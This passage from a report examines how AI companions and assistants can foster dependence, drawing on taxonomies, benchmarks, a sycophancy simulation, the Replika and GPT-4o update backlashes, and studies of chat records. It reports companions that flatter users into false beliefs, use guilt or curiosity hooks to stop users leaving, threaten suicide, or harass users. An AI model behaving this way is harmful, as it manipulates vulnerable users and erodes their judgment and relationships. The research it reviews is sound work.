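The design separates how often a model behaves manipulatively (propensity) from whether the behavior works on people (efficacy). Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, and results from one part of the world did not necessarily carry over to another.

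This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace long studies with the inexpensive static tests that Ibrahim and colleagues suggested. These tests work only if a pattern of replies has similar effects across models and populations. For manipulation, at least, that link seems unreliable, so a count of suspicious replies may rank models in the wrong order.

The study measures changes in users' opinions, so it is a limited test of dependence. An assistant can become the only one a user talks to without changing her opinions, and Ruth's might have done so without ever trying to persuade her. The study's method would be easier to reuse than its measure, since researchers could also randomly assign people to assistants that differ in one feature and compare their social lives afterwards.

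### The answers side by side

| Source | Names dependence or loss of agency? | Test attached? | Many turns or sessions? | Who can change the system, and can users contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Yes, both | No | No test to run | Records who caused a risk, not who controls the system |
| NIST | Yes, as over-reliance and emotional entanglement | Suggests monitoring and user studies, with no set measure of dependence | Suggests continual monitoring | Partly, through feedback, recourse and appeals against outcomes |
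| *AILuminate* | No | Yes, for its twelve hazards | No, one prompt and one reply | No |
| European Commission | Not by name; manipulation and public mental health come closest | Yes, for systemic risks | Manipulation entry mentions many turns | Covers human control of models, not users' control |
| Google DeepMind | Its manipulation level concerns changed beliefs and behavior | Yes, with human participants | Attitudes before and after an intervention | Not what the study measures |

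Both general lists of risks explicitly name emotional dependence (second column), and one also mentions social ties, so the claim that frameworks lack the vocabulary is too strong. But the sources that name dependence set no measure for it, and the strictest tests are for other things, so the sceptics' confidence looks misplaced too. A company could pass every test in the table with an assistant that affected all its users the way Ruth's affected her.

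The right-hand column has the fewest entries. This is less surprising given that all these documents set out to describe what AI systems might do to people, while companies have the power to issue updates.

### What goes into the datasets

Freely downloadable prompt sets matter more to working engineers than official lists do. Ifländer and colleagues cite a review of 144 open safety datasets by Röttger and colleagues. The vast majority dealt with content that is factually dangerous, toxic, biased or a violation of privacy, with little coverage of emotional harm. They also cite a review by Rauh and colleagues, which found that most evaluations focus on the model and overlook its effects once people are using it.

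The count of 144 datasets is good evidence of what researchers have shared but weaker evidence of what developers run, because it leaves out AI companies' private tests and gives unused datasets the same weight as widely used ones. It also doesn't show whether a harm has few datasets because researchers neglected it or because the data are hard to collect. Anyone can write a thousand prompts that ask for bomb recipes, but collecting a thousand records of people's friendships before and after they started using an assistant would take a year, funding and the consent of everyone involved.

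Ifländer and colleagues similarly criticize the International AI Safety Report, the most prominent survey of the field. They say its 2025 edition, which represented 96 researchers from 30 nations, framed safety around misuse, misinformation and capabilities and treated emotional harms as peripheral. This is their reading of a single edition, and it implies that the report did include emotional harms.

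News coverage shows a similar pattern. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out 20,935 that described effects of AI, then sorted the negative effects by the MIT repository's domains. Socioeconomic and environmental risks dominated, while human-computer interaction got less attention. Press attention is a poor guide to how common a harm is, but it affects safety work because many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, come from newspaper stories. Newspapers report on a chatbot that encourages a suicide but not on a user whose weekly dinner with other people becomes monthly, so the second kind of harm is unlikely to enter the records from which people compile the next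 list of risks.

### Three separate gaps

People who say that safety work "misses" relational harm may mean that no category exists for it, that a category exists but has no test, or that a test exists but measures the wrong unit of analysis. Each problem needs a different fix, and applying the wrong one can make the situation look better than it is.

If MLCommons added a thirteenth category for emotional dependence, a test that graded individual replies would still miss what happened to Ruth. The test might use a thousand prompts, such as "I don't need my friends any more, I have you," and graders would mark a reply as violating if it encouraged the user to withdraw. This would be worth having, since some products would probably fail and a failing grade would embarrass the companies that make them. But Ruth's assistant would pass, because it never said a word against her friends, and companies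 could advertise their grades even though the test didn't detect harm like hers.

Lengthening the test also fails unless evaluators have something new to look for. They could follow a thousand users for three months, read every message and report the number of violating replies, but if the list of violations stayed the same, Ruth's three months would add nothing to the total.

A test for relational harm also needs a threshold, and none of the taxonomies includes one. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists weakened social ties as a possible effect of overreliance, but people also lose touch with friends for reasons unconnected with AI. The MLCommons grading scale suggests a way to account for this, because it defines a good result by comparison with a reference system instead of by an absolute number. Suppose that over three months 6% of the people using a reference assistant stopped seeing a friend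 they used to meet regularly, and that 12% of comparable people using a new assistant did. The ratio is 2, which would earn a Fair on the MLCommons scale. By adding a third group that used no assistant, evaluators could also tell whether the reference assistant contributed to the problem. They would still have to decide whether a lapsed friendship is a harm or a preference.

Two of the lists name most of what happened to Ruth in the spring, but neither provides a way to detect it. The one-sided advice about her partner is hard to catch mainly because tests grade replies one at a time. A grader who saw forty such replies together might object to a pattern that no single reply reveals. Her distress in June also has a category, since NIST's emotional entanglement plainly covers people who suffer when a system goes away. No category covers the company's standing ability to change the assistant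 without telling her.

That last gap is the easiest to fill, because a reviewer with the company's contracts and release procedures might be able to do it in an afternoon, without an experiment. NIST already asks organisations to write down what recourse users have, so there is a precedent for recording this kind of information in a risk document.

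## Who has more knowledge and control: the user, the system or the company

Contracts can show that the company is allowed to change Ruth's assistant, but they aren't enough to work out what Ruth, the assistant and the company each know and can do to one another. Ruth can delete the assistant tonight, and the company can replace it while she sleeps. The assistant has some influence over what she believes about her partner.

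### Who remembers the relationship

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) defines memory power asymmetry as an imbalance in which one party can record, keep, retrieve and combine the shared history of a relationship far better than the other, and can therefore choose when to bring it up and how to interpret it. Ruth, for example, remembers perhaps a dozen of her conversations from the spring in any detail, while the company may have a transcript of every one. In a friendship, both people forget most of what they say to each other. Dorri and Zwick think this helps people forgive old quarrels and change, because neither friend has a full record of the other's worst moments.

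They distinguish this from ordinary information asymmetry, as when a dealer knows about a fault in a car and the buyer does not. Ruth, by contrast, was present for every conversation the company has on file. The asymmetry doesn't depend on a breach of privacy, since a company that never leaks or misuses a transcript still has a better record than she does.

In their account, memory has four dimensions: persistence (how long memories last), accuracy (how faithful they are to what happened), accessibility (how easily someone can search and retrieve them) and integration (how far they are linked across time, topics and channels). Four mechanisms turn an advantage in these dimensions into power.

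| Mechanism | How it works | What it could look like for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic memory deployment | The system brings up some episodes and omits others | When she thinks of cancelling, it reminds her how much it helped in April |
| Narrative control | Whoever has the archive has the authoritative version of events | She remembers advice to refuse the job, but a log says otherwise and people believe the log |
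| Dependence asymmetry | The user relies on the system to remember for her and would lose that by switching | She no longer recalls why she decided to stay with her partner |
| Vulnerability accumulation | Separate disclosures add up to a map of where someone is easy to influence | The company could work out that she is loneliest after quarrels |

Dorri and Zwick offer a framework and predictions for other researchers to test, but no data of their own. One prediction is that a moderate amount of AI memory improves people's well-being, but that years of memory collected across many parts of life reduce it.

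They also treat the AI and the organisation behind it as one party, although the two may have access to very different amounts of a user's history. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026), explains that a companion's memory system selects parts of old conversations to bring into the current one. The assistant that answers Ruth in July may therefore have access to less of their spring conversations than she remembers, even if the company's servers hold all of them. When the assistant forgets her friend's name, she may conclude that nobody is keeping a record.

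Ruth also knows a lot that the company doesn't, such as how her partner sounded when he said the words she pasted in, and whether she went to the dinner she said she would go to. If the app lets her scroll back through old chats, she can also check a disputed memory, which weakens narrative control. But she can do this only while the company keeps the chats and shows them to her.

### How agreement can mislead a careful user

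The company could also know how often the assistant agrees with people regardless of whether they are right, which Ruth cannot easily find out. To see why this matters, suppose Ruth thinks the odds are even that her partner was unfair in a quarrel. She asks a friend who is twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. If the friend agrees, Ruth should double her odds to 2 to 1.

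Now suppose she also doubles her odds each time the assistant agrees with her. After five replies her odds are 32 to 1, and she is 97% sure. But if the assistant would have agreed whether or not she was right, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still be at even odds however many times it agrees.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone who reasons perfectly could still become confident of something false. The work was prompted by cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

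Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given what she believes about the chatbot. She wants to know whether some claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at even odds. The claim is in fact true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with 70% probability and says the opposite with 30%.
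2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it gives whichever reply most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

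The chatbot has no access to the truth and is not set up to persuade the user of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. If she takes the chatbot to be impartial, each piece of evidence for the false answer multiplies her odds on it by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). Starting from even odds, she passes 99% once she has heard twelve more pieces of evidence for the false answer than against it.

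They ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of π, from 0 to 1. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but were significantly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of the users spiralled, because the chatbot invented everything and the first opinion a user voiced decided where she ended up. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level above zero. False information therefore caused only part of the problem, and the rest came from the loop in which the user's opinion shaped the reply and the reply strengthened the opinion. They cite 2025 measurements that put π between 0.5 and 0.7 for leading models.

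Making the chatbot truthful reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the model, when the user leans toward the false answer, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports that answer, and a truthful but sycophantic chatbot will report one that does. An impartial chatbot would report such a piece only 40% of the time. Everything the user hears is true, but she hears misleading facts more often than she should and gives them full weight.

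Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She started out thinking that every level of π was equally likely and updated her estimate during the conversation. She spiraled much less often at every level of π, but still significantly more often than the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range, the chatbot echoed her so closely that she soon stopped believing it. At moderate levels, enough of its replies were honest that she had reason to keep listening, so some of the flattery influenced her. Combining the warning with a truthful chatbot did not eliminate spirals either. Selective truths were more dangerous to the informed user than inventions because they were harder to detect.

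Still, the warning removed most of the risk that a warning could remove. A general result in probability theory limits what remains. A user who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot accurately can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible, which is far below half. Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates still matter at scale, and quote the remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

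Real users are likely to do worse than the ideal user. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral. The simulated user, however, has nobody else to ask. A friend at the weekly dinner who said "it sounds like you were both tired" would break the loop, so the model fits Ruth better in May than in March.

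The simulation doesn't show how often any of this happens to people, but it does show that Ruth needs to know the assistant's π to discount its agreement correctly. She can estimate π only from her own conversations, whereas the company can put the same quarrel to the model a thousand times, half from her side and half from her partner's, and count how often it agrees. Publishing that rate would give her much of the information she needs, while a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would give her almost none.

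### What happens when a company changes the companion

Companies' control is easier to see than their knowledge because they have used it in public. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka then removed sexual roleplay for all users without warning, and companions that used to flirt began to answer "let's change the subject".

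In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because people were posting much more, so the share of negative posts is more informative than the count. That share rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with a fall of about one point over the same weeks of 2022. Posts containing terms associated with mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%).

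These figures show that many users were upset, but they are rough. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing their Replika. The mental health terms appeared in fewer than 1% of posts even after the update, and using one in a forum post does not establish that the user had a mental health condition.

To test cause and effect, the same team asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update to their app. Some read that their companion was unchanged, and others read that it had turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that the company would let them go back to the old version. All participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn.

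| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to undo a change reduced mourning after a bad update, but only by about a quarter. It slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Participants lost nothing in this experiment and were only predicting their grief, which people don't always do well. But the result suggests that users value being able to undo a change for more than the features it restores.

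A later paper by De Freitas and colleagues extends the comparison to a general-purpose assistant. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum after the February 2023 change, and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 reportedly made the assistant colder and less sycophantic. Users of both products described a companion that was "gone" or had become "someone else". OpenAI had advertised its update in advance and Luka had not, so notice alone did not prevent the reaction. The products are too different to show how much notice helped. De Freitas cautions that Reddit users are a self-selected group who probably react more strongly than most.

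When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it cut off most users' access to the older GPT-4o model, and thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Both figures include the 6% that expressed both, so about two-thirds of the posts expressed neither. Many people objected to losing the choice itself. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Because the posts come from a protest, they don't show how common attachment is among ChatGPT's users.

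The protesters who called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless" may also have misjudged what had changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, concluded that the difference was not in empathy. Even users who notice a change at once may have no way to find out what the company did.

Both protests partly succeeded. Within two months Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 return to their old Replika. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option but later scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026, as The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports. This fits Emerson's point that weaker parties gain power by banding together. But each company decided which users got the old version back, and OpenAI also decided for how long.

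Governments can override companies. A Chinese policy that took effect in July 2026 banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", as quoted in *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (Sixth Tone, 2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps, according to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. She compared the loss to having her parents force the couple apart.

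Companies are not solely to blame for losses like hers, but even a company under orders usually has some choice about how to comply. The Italian order concerned Italians' data, but Luka changed the app worldwide. ByteDance stopped users of its Doubao assistant from talking to their characters in July but kept their data until 15 October, according to 爱范儿. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how these relationships end, found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for them.

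### What companions do when users try to leave

A user's main protection against a company she dislikes is to stop using its product. Many companion apps make this slightly harder when she says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested 200 farewells on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

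Across five of the six companion apps, 37.4% of replies to a user's goodbye tried to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too early or that the companion would suffer without them. Others hinted at a secret or a selfie, and a few described the companion physically holding the user back.

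Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies, but the figures for the other apps don't prove that their makers asked for such replies. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users create the characters on Character.AI, so some of the clinginess may have come from a persona that another user wrote. A model can also learn to write such replies from romantic fiction. In either case, the company is the one that could measure and fix the problem.

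To find out whether the tactics work, the same researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a friendly farewell, participants sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds. After "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The other four tactics also kept people longer, but less so. People stayed out of curiosity or because they were annoyed enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, and in about three-quarters the participant repeated that they were leaving.

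An extra minute and a half is little time to lose, and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, so it does not seem to depend on a relationship. Neither experiment shows how a plea to stay would affect someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. On a 100-point scale, the reply in which the companion grabs the user by the arm scored 74, against 46 for a neutral goodbye. The "one more thing" reply scored 43, which was not significantly different from neutral. Customers would apparently punish companies for the arm-grabbing reply, the crudest tactic, but tolerate the "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective.

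*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examined longer relationships through interviews with 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Some were still in the relationship and others had left, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship unprompted. Some begged for love or started sexual exchanges that the users did not want. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide.

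Chen and Hiniker recruited on forums and approached people who had already posted about their experiences, so the study cannot show how common such behavior is. The chat histories are good evidence that it happens. They are weaker evidence that companies design companions this way because they profit when users stay, since a transcript doesn't show why a system's makers let it write what it did. The threat also gave the companion no actual power, because the user could have closed the app at any moment and only a feeling that leaving would be cruel could have stopped them.

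### What users control

Users have a good deal of power over AI companions, more than anyone should have over a human partner. They set the companion's persona, decide when to talk and what to reveal, and can delete the companion without giving a reason. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang et al., 2026) draws on more than 62 hours of interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with chatbots. It reports that users actively build what makes the relationship feel authentic to them. Members of the community swap guides to writing prompts, compare persona settings and work out together how a model update has changed their partners.

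Some users also resist updates. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that when updates disrupt a companion's behavior, users write instructions to restore its manner, or they move it to another company's platform. In June, Ruth could have pasted a few of the old jokes into the settings and asked for more like them. That might have worked well enough for her to forget the update. Ruth therefore has more control than the assistant, but the company could still limit what her instructions do or remove the setting.

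Some users don't feel free to leave or delete a companion, even though they can. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. According to that summary, users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to look after. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the chatbot Jessie. In the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, 43% of participants replied politely, and one wrote, "You take care of yourself too". A person who believes that deleting a companion would hurt it can still delete it but will find it harder to do so, which gives the system influence whether or not the belief is true.

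Pang and colleagues interviewed a woman who had been in a relationship with an AI partner for four months. She had feared losing him to "the edicts of the platform", which she called an invisible hand forever revising the terms of their belonging. He assured her that nothing could end their love. Although she could have had him say almost anything, neither of them could prevent the platform from ending the relationship.

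### When the company itself changes hands

In late 2026, users of Character.AI learned that even the company controlling a companion can change. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Delaware court was due to consider the deals on 7 and 8 December.

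The sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's report on the auction (2026). Attorneys general from 42 states and territories had tried to block it over the privacy of children's data, saying that 2.1 million of the American accounts belonged to minors (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). Character.AI first tried to keep the people behind Smirks and Pangs secret, and named the investment firm Octave Advisors only after the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. An earlier draft of the sale contract had left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted for users' data (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

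Memory power asymmetry looks more serious after a sale like this. A teenager who confided in a character in 2024 may have trusted Character.AI with the transcript, or more likely never thought about it, but she had no chance to decide whether to trust Octave. On Pettit's view, users should worry about a possible future owner only in proportion to how likely it is, but this buyer was incorporated on 13 November, so no user could have estimated how likely it was to become the owner.

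The sale also shows the limits of a company's power. Character.AI still had about 12 million monthly users when it filed, but it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Reuters figures that 爱范儿 cites. The company could rewrite any character overnight, but it could not guarantee that the character would still exist the following spring.

### Whether leaving, exporting or self-hosting changes the answer

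The company controls most of what matters to a user who wants the relationship to continue. It decides how the companion behaves, whether the old version survives and what happens to the records, subject to regulators, courts and its own finances. The user has most of the control over whether to continue, and she knows more than anyone else about her own life. The system can influence her beliefs and delay her departure, but it cannot prevent an update or guarantee its promises against the company's decisions.

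Three options could shift this balance in her favor.

| What the user does | Company's power to change her companion | Company's record of the past | Risk from a system that agrees too readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Ends, because she no longer has the companion | Remains unless the company deletes it | Ends with this system |
| Exports her data | Unchanged | Remains, but she now has a copy | Unchanged |
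| Runs a model on her own computer | None over that model | None of the new conversations | Depends on the model she chooses |

The ability to leave gives a user real power, but it is less useful when she is complaining about losing her companion, because leaving causes that loss. Her threat to leave also has little influence on the company unless many others make it too. After the 2023 Replika update, posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, and Luka restored the old version for existing customers the next month.

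Exporting data helps users with memory more than with control. With a copy of her chats, Ruth could check what the assistant had told her about the job. She could also give the file to a rival assistant, which would make switching easier and reduce her dependence on the company. Dorri and Zwick predict that strong rights to move data between providers would have this effect across markets. Character.AI's users could export their data, but they had no promise that their characters could move with them if the service closed. As 爱范儿 points out, a chat log records what a character said, not how it would answer the next message. That answer depends on the model, the memory system and the safety rules, which the user cannot download.

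Running a model at home is the only option that lets a user keep a companion without the company being able to change it. The practice is no longer fringe. Pang and colleagues mention open-source tools such as SillyTavern and KoboldAI, whose Discord communities have more than 50,000 members. Running a model at home works best for people who start that way. Someone who has spent two years with a companion on a company's servers can take the persona and chat logs home, but she must run them on a different model and may feel that she has replaced her companion herself.

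Self-hosting also does not by itself reduce sycophancy. A model on Ruth's own computer could agree with her forty times in a row as easily as the company's did, and the calculation that took her from even odds to 32 to 1 would be the same. She would not receive the company's updates, including any that made the model flatter her less. She would have to test the model herself to learn how readily it agreed with people who were wrong.

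## What records of real conversations show

To tell whether Ruth is unusual, researchers need other people's conversations, and companies hold most of those. Four teams have each obtained some in a different way: one worked with a company, one asked users to donate their chat histories, one collected screenshots that users had posted, and one recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Their headline figures range from less than one conversation in a thousand to nearly two-thirds of transcripts.

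### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has by far the largest sample, with 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude drawn at random from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233.

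The researchers looked for disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person in a situation holds false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the ratings mostly concern disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. A doctor has this potential because she controls a patient's access to treatment and much of what he understands about his illness. Whether she disempowers him depends on whether she acts in what he considers his interest.

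| Kind of potential | What could happen | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant leads the user to false beliefs | It confirms that the government is plotting against her |
| Value judgment distortion | The user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong | She trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that should express her values | It makes many decisions for her in several areas of life |

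The model rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it to get through the day, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind was severe potential for reality distortion, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in ten thousand conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

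About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to what happens to people who use an assistant as Ruth does.

Some of the conversations resemble hers. Users asked "am I wrong" and "does he love me", and the assistant called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. In conversations with potential for reality distortion, the assistant had usually agreed with something the user already believed, most often about what another person was thinking, and had rarely made things up. This pattern is close to the loop of opinion and agreement that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

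Ruth's chats would receive low ratings. Occasionally asking for the assistant's opinion on a question of values counts as mild, and regularly asking it to judge right and wrong counts as moderate. Because each rating covers one conversation, a user who asked for an opinion once an evening for forty evenings could receive forty mild ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual, not just potential, reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). Some users regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or confronted people because of false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed, and most of them still held those beliefs. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret following the assistant's advice have no particular reason to come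 back and say so.

Actual disempowerment was more common where the amplifying factors were stronger, and it was most closely linked to authority and attachment. This is consistent with dependence making people easier to harm, but a correlation within single conversations doesn't show which came first. People who are already losing control of events may also become more dependent on an assistant.

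All these figures depend on how accurately the model rated conversations. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, and the model's ratings matched theirs exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rating of "moderate" is within one level of everything except "none". In a separate test, the screening model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

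False alarms could matter more, because the 1,140 severe cases are only about 1% of the 110,233 conversations the larger model rated. If the model wrongly marked 1% of the harmless ones as severe, its mistakes could account for almost all 1,140 cases, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Sharma and colleagues say their rates are not high-precision estimates. The safest reading of 0.076% is "somewhere below one in a thousand".

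### Reliance in companion apps

Nearly everyone in that sample was using a general-purpose assistant for ordinary tasks, whereas Nguyen and colleagues studied people who had chosen an AI companion. Of 303 adult users of Character.AI and Replika who had answered an earlier survey, 167 had agreed to donate their chats. After removing transcripts that were entirely fictional roleplay and people who sent only screenshots, the researchers had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five coders read each transcript and kept the labels that a majority supported.

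Nguyen and colleagues looked for 14 behaviors related to emotional overreliance and found at least one in 72 transcripts, or 63.2%. Many of the behaviors are mild. In 58 of the 72, the user treated the AI as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its "life as a spy". The most frequent behavior was sharing one's private life, so Ruth's conversations would have counted from the first evening she mentioned her partner. The more worrying signs were rare. Five transcripts contained a statement that the user had no need to talk to other people, and one contained a sign of compulsive return to the app. They do not treat any single behavior as proof of overreliance, so their figure does not mean that 63.2% of companion users rely on AI too much.

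Only 9.8% of users' turns contained one of these behaviors, and five transcripts accounted for 60.7% of those turns. Half of the affected transcripts had four such turns or fewer. So a few people relied on their companions intensely, while most did so occasionally.

Relational harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). In one, a man told Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and Replika responded by asking his name. A user of another companion was sad to be venting to an AI because they seemed to have nobody else. Negative emotions, anger and distress made up about half of the 117 instances of harm. There was one divorce and one case in which the AI displaced a human relationship.

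Nguyen and colleagues separate reliance from harm, but their list of harms includes dependency and attachment, which accounted for 24 of the 117 instances. Emotional dependence on the AI coincided with harm 25 times, and in 11 of those cases the harm was dependency. Part of the overlap between reliance and harm therefore comes from how the two are defined.

The records are also short for a study of relationships. Only 63 donors' files had usable dates, and half of those histories covered a few hours or less. A harm that takes three months to develop, as Ruth's did, had little chance of appearing in them. People with something painful in their chats may also have been less willing to donate them.

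### What the chatbots wrote

Zhang and colleagues classified the AI's behavior in 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 Replika users posted on the forum r/replika between March 2017 and March 2023. Most posts were screenshots of a few exchanges. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o coded the rest. Harmful behavior by the AI appeared in 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) and fell into six categories.

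| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing a sexual advance after the user says stop |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user says her daughter was bullied |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Claiming that the French Open is a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Telling a user "You're a failure" |
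| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Cheerfully encouraging a user who mentions suicide |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it has been watching the user |

Relational transgression, the category closest to this report's subject, includes disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. In one case of control, a user asked Replika whether to leave work early, and it answered yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!"

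These percentages come from a selected sample, because people post what shocks or amuses them. In one popular challenge on the forum, users gave their Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do, which must have raised the count of violent replies. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm. The researchers found harm in 454 (22.7%) of the 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts they coded themselves, well below the rate for the whole set. Most of the excerpts also come from systems much weaker than today's, so blunders like the one about the French Open are probably a poor guide to current products.

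The other half of their scheme, which may stay useful longer, assigns the AI one of four roles based on who started the harmful behavior and how directly the AI took part.

| | AI takes part directly | AI takes part indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts it | Perpetrator: it insults the user | Instigator: it suggests that the user take drugs |
| User starts it | Facilitator: it helps the user drink to excess | Enabler: it endorses a harmful plan or fails to object |

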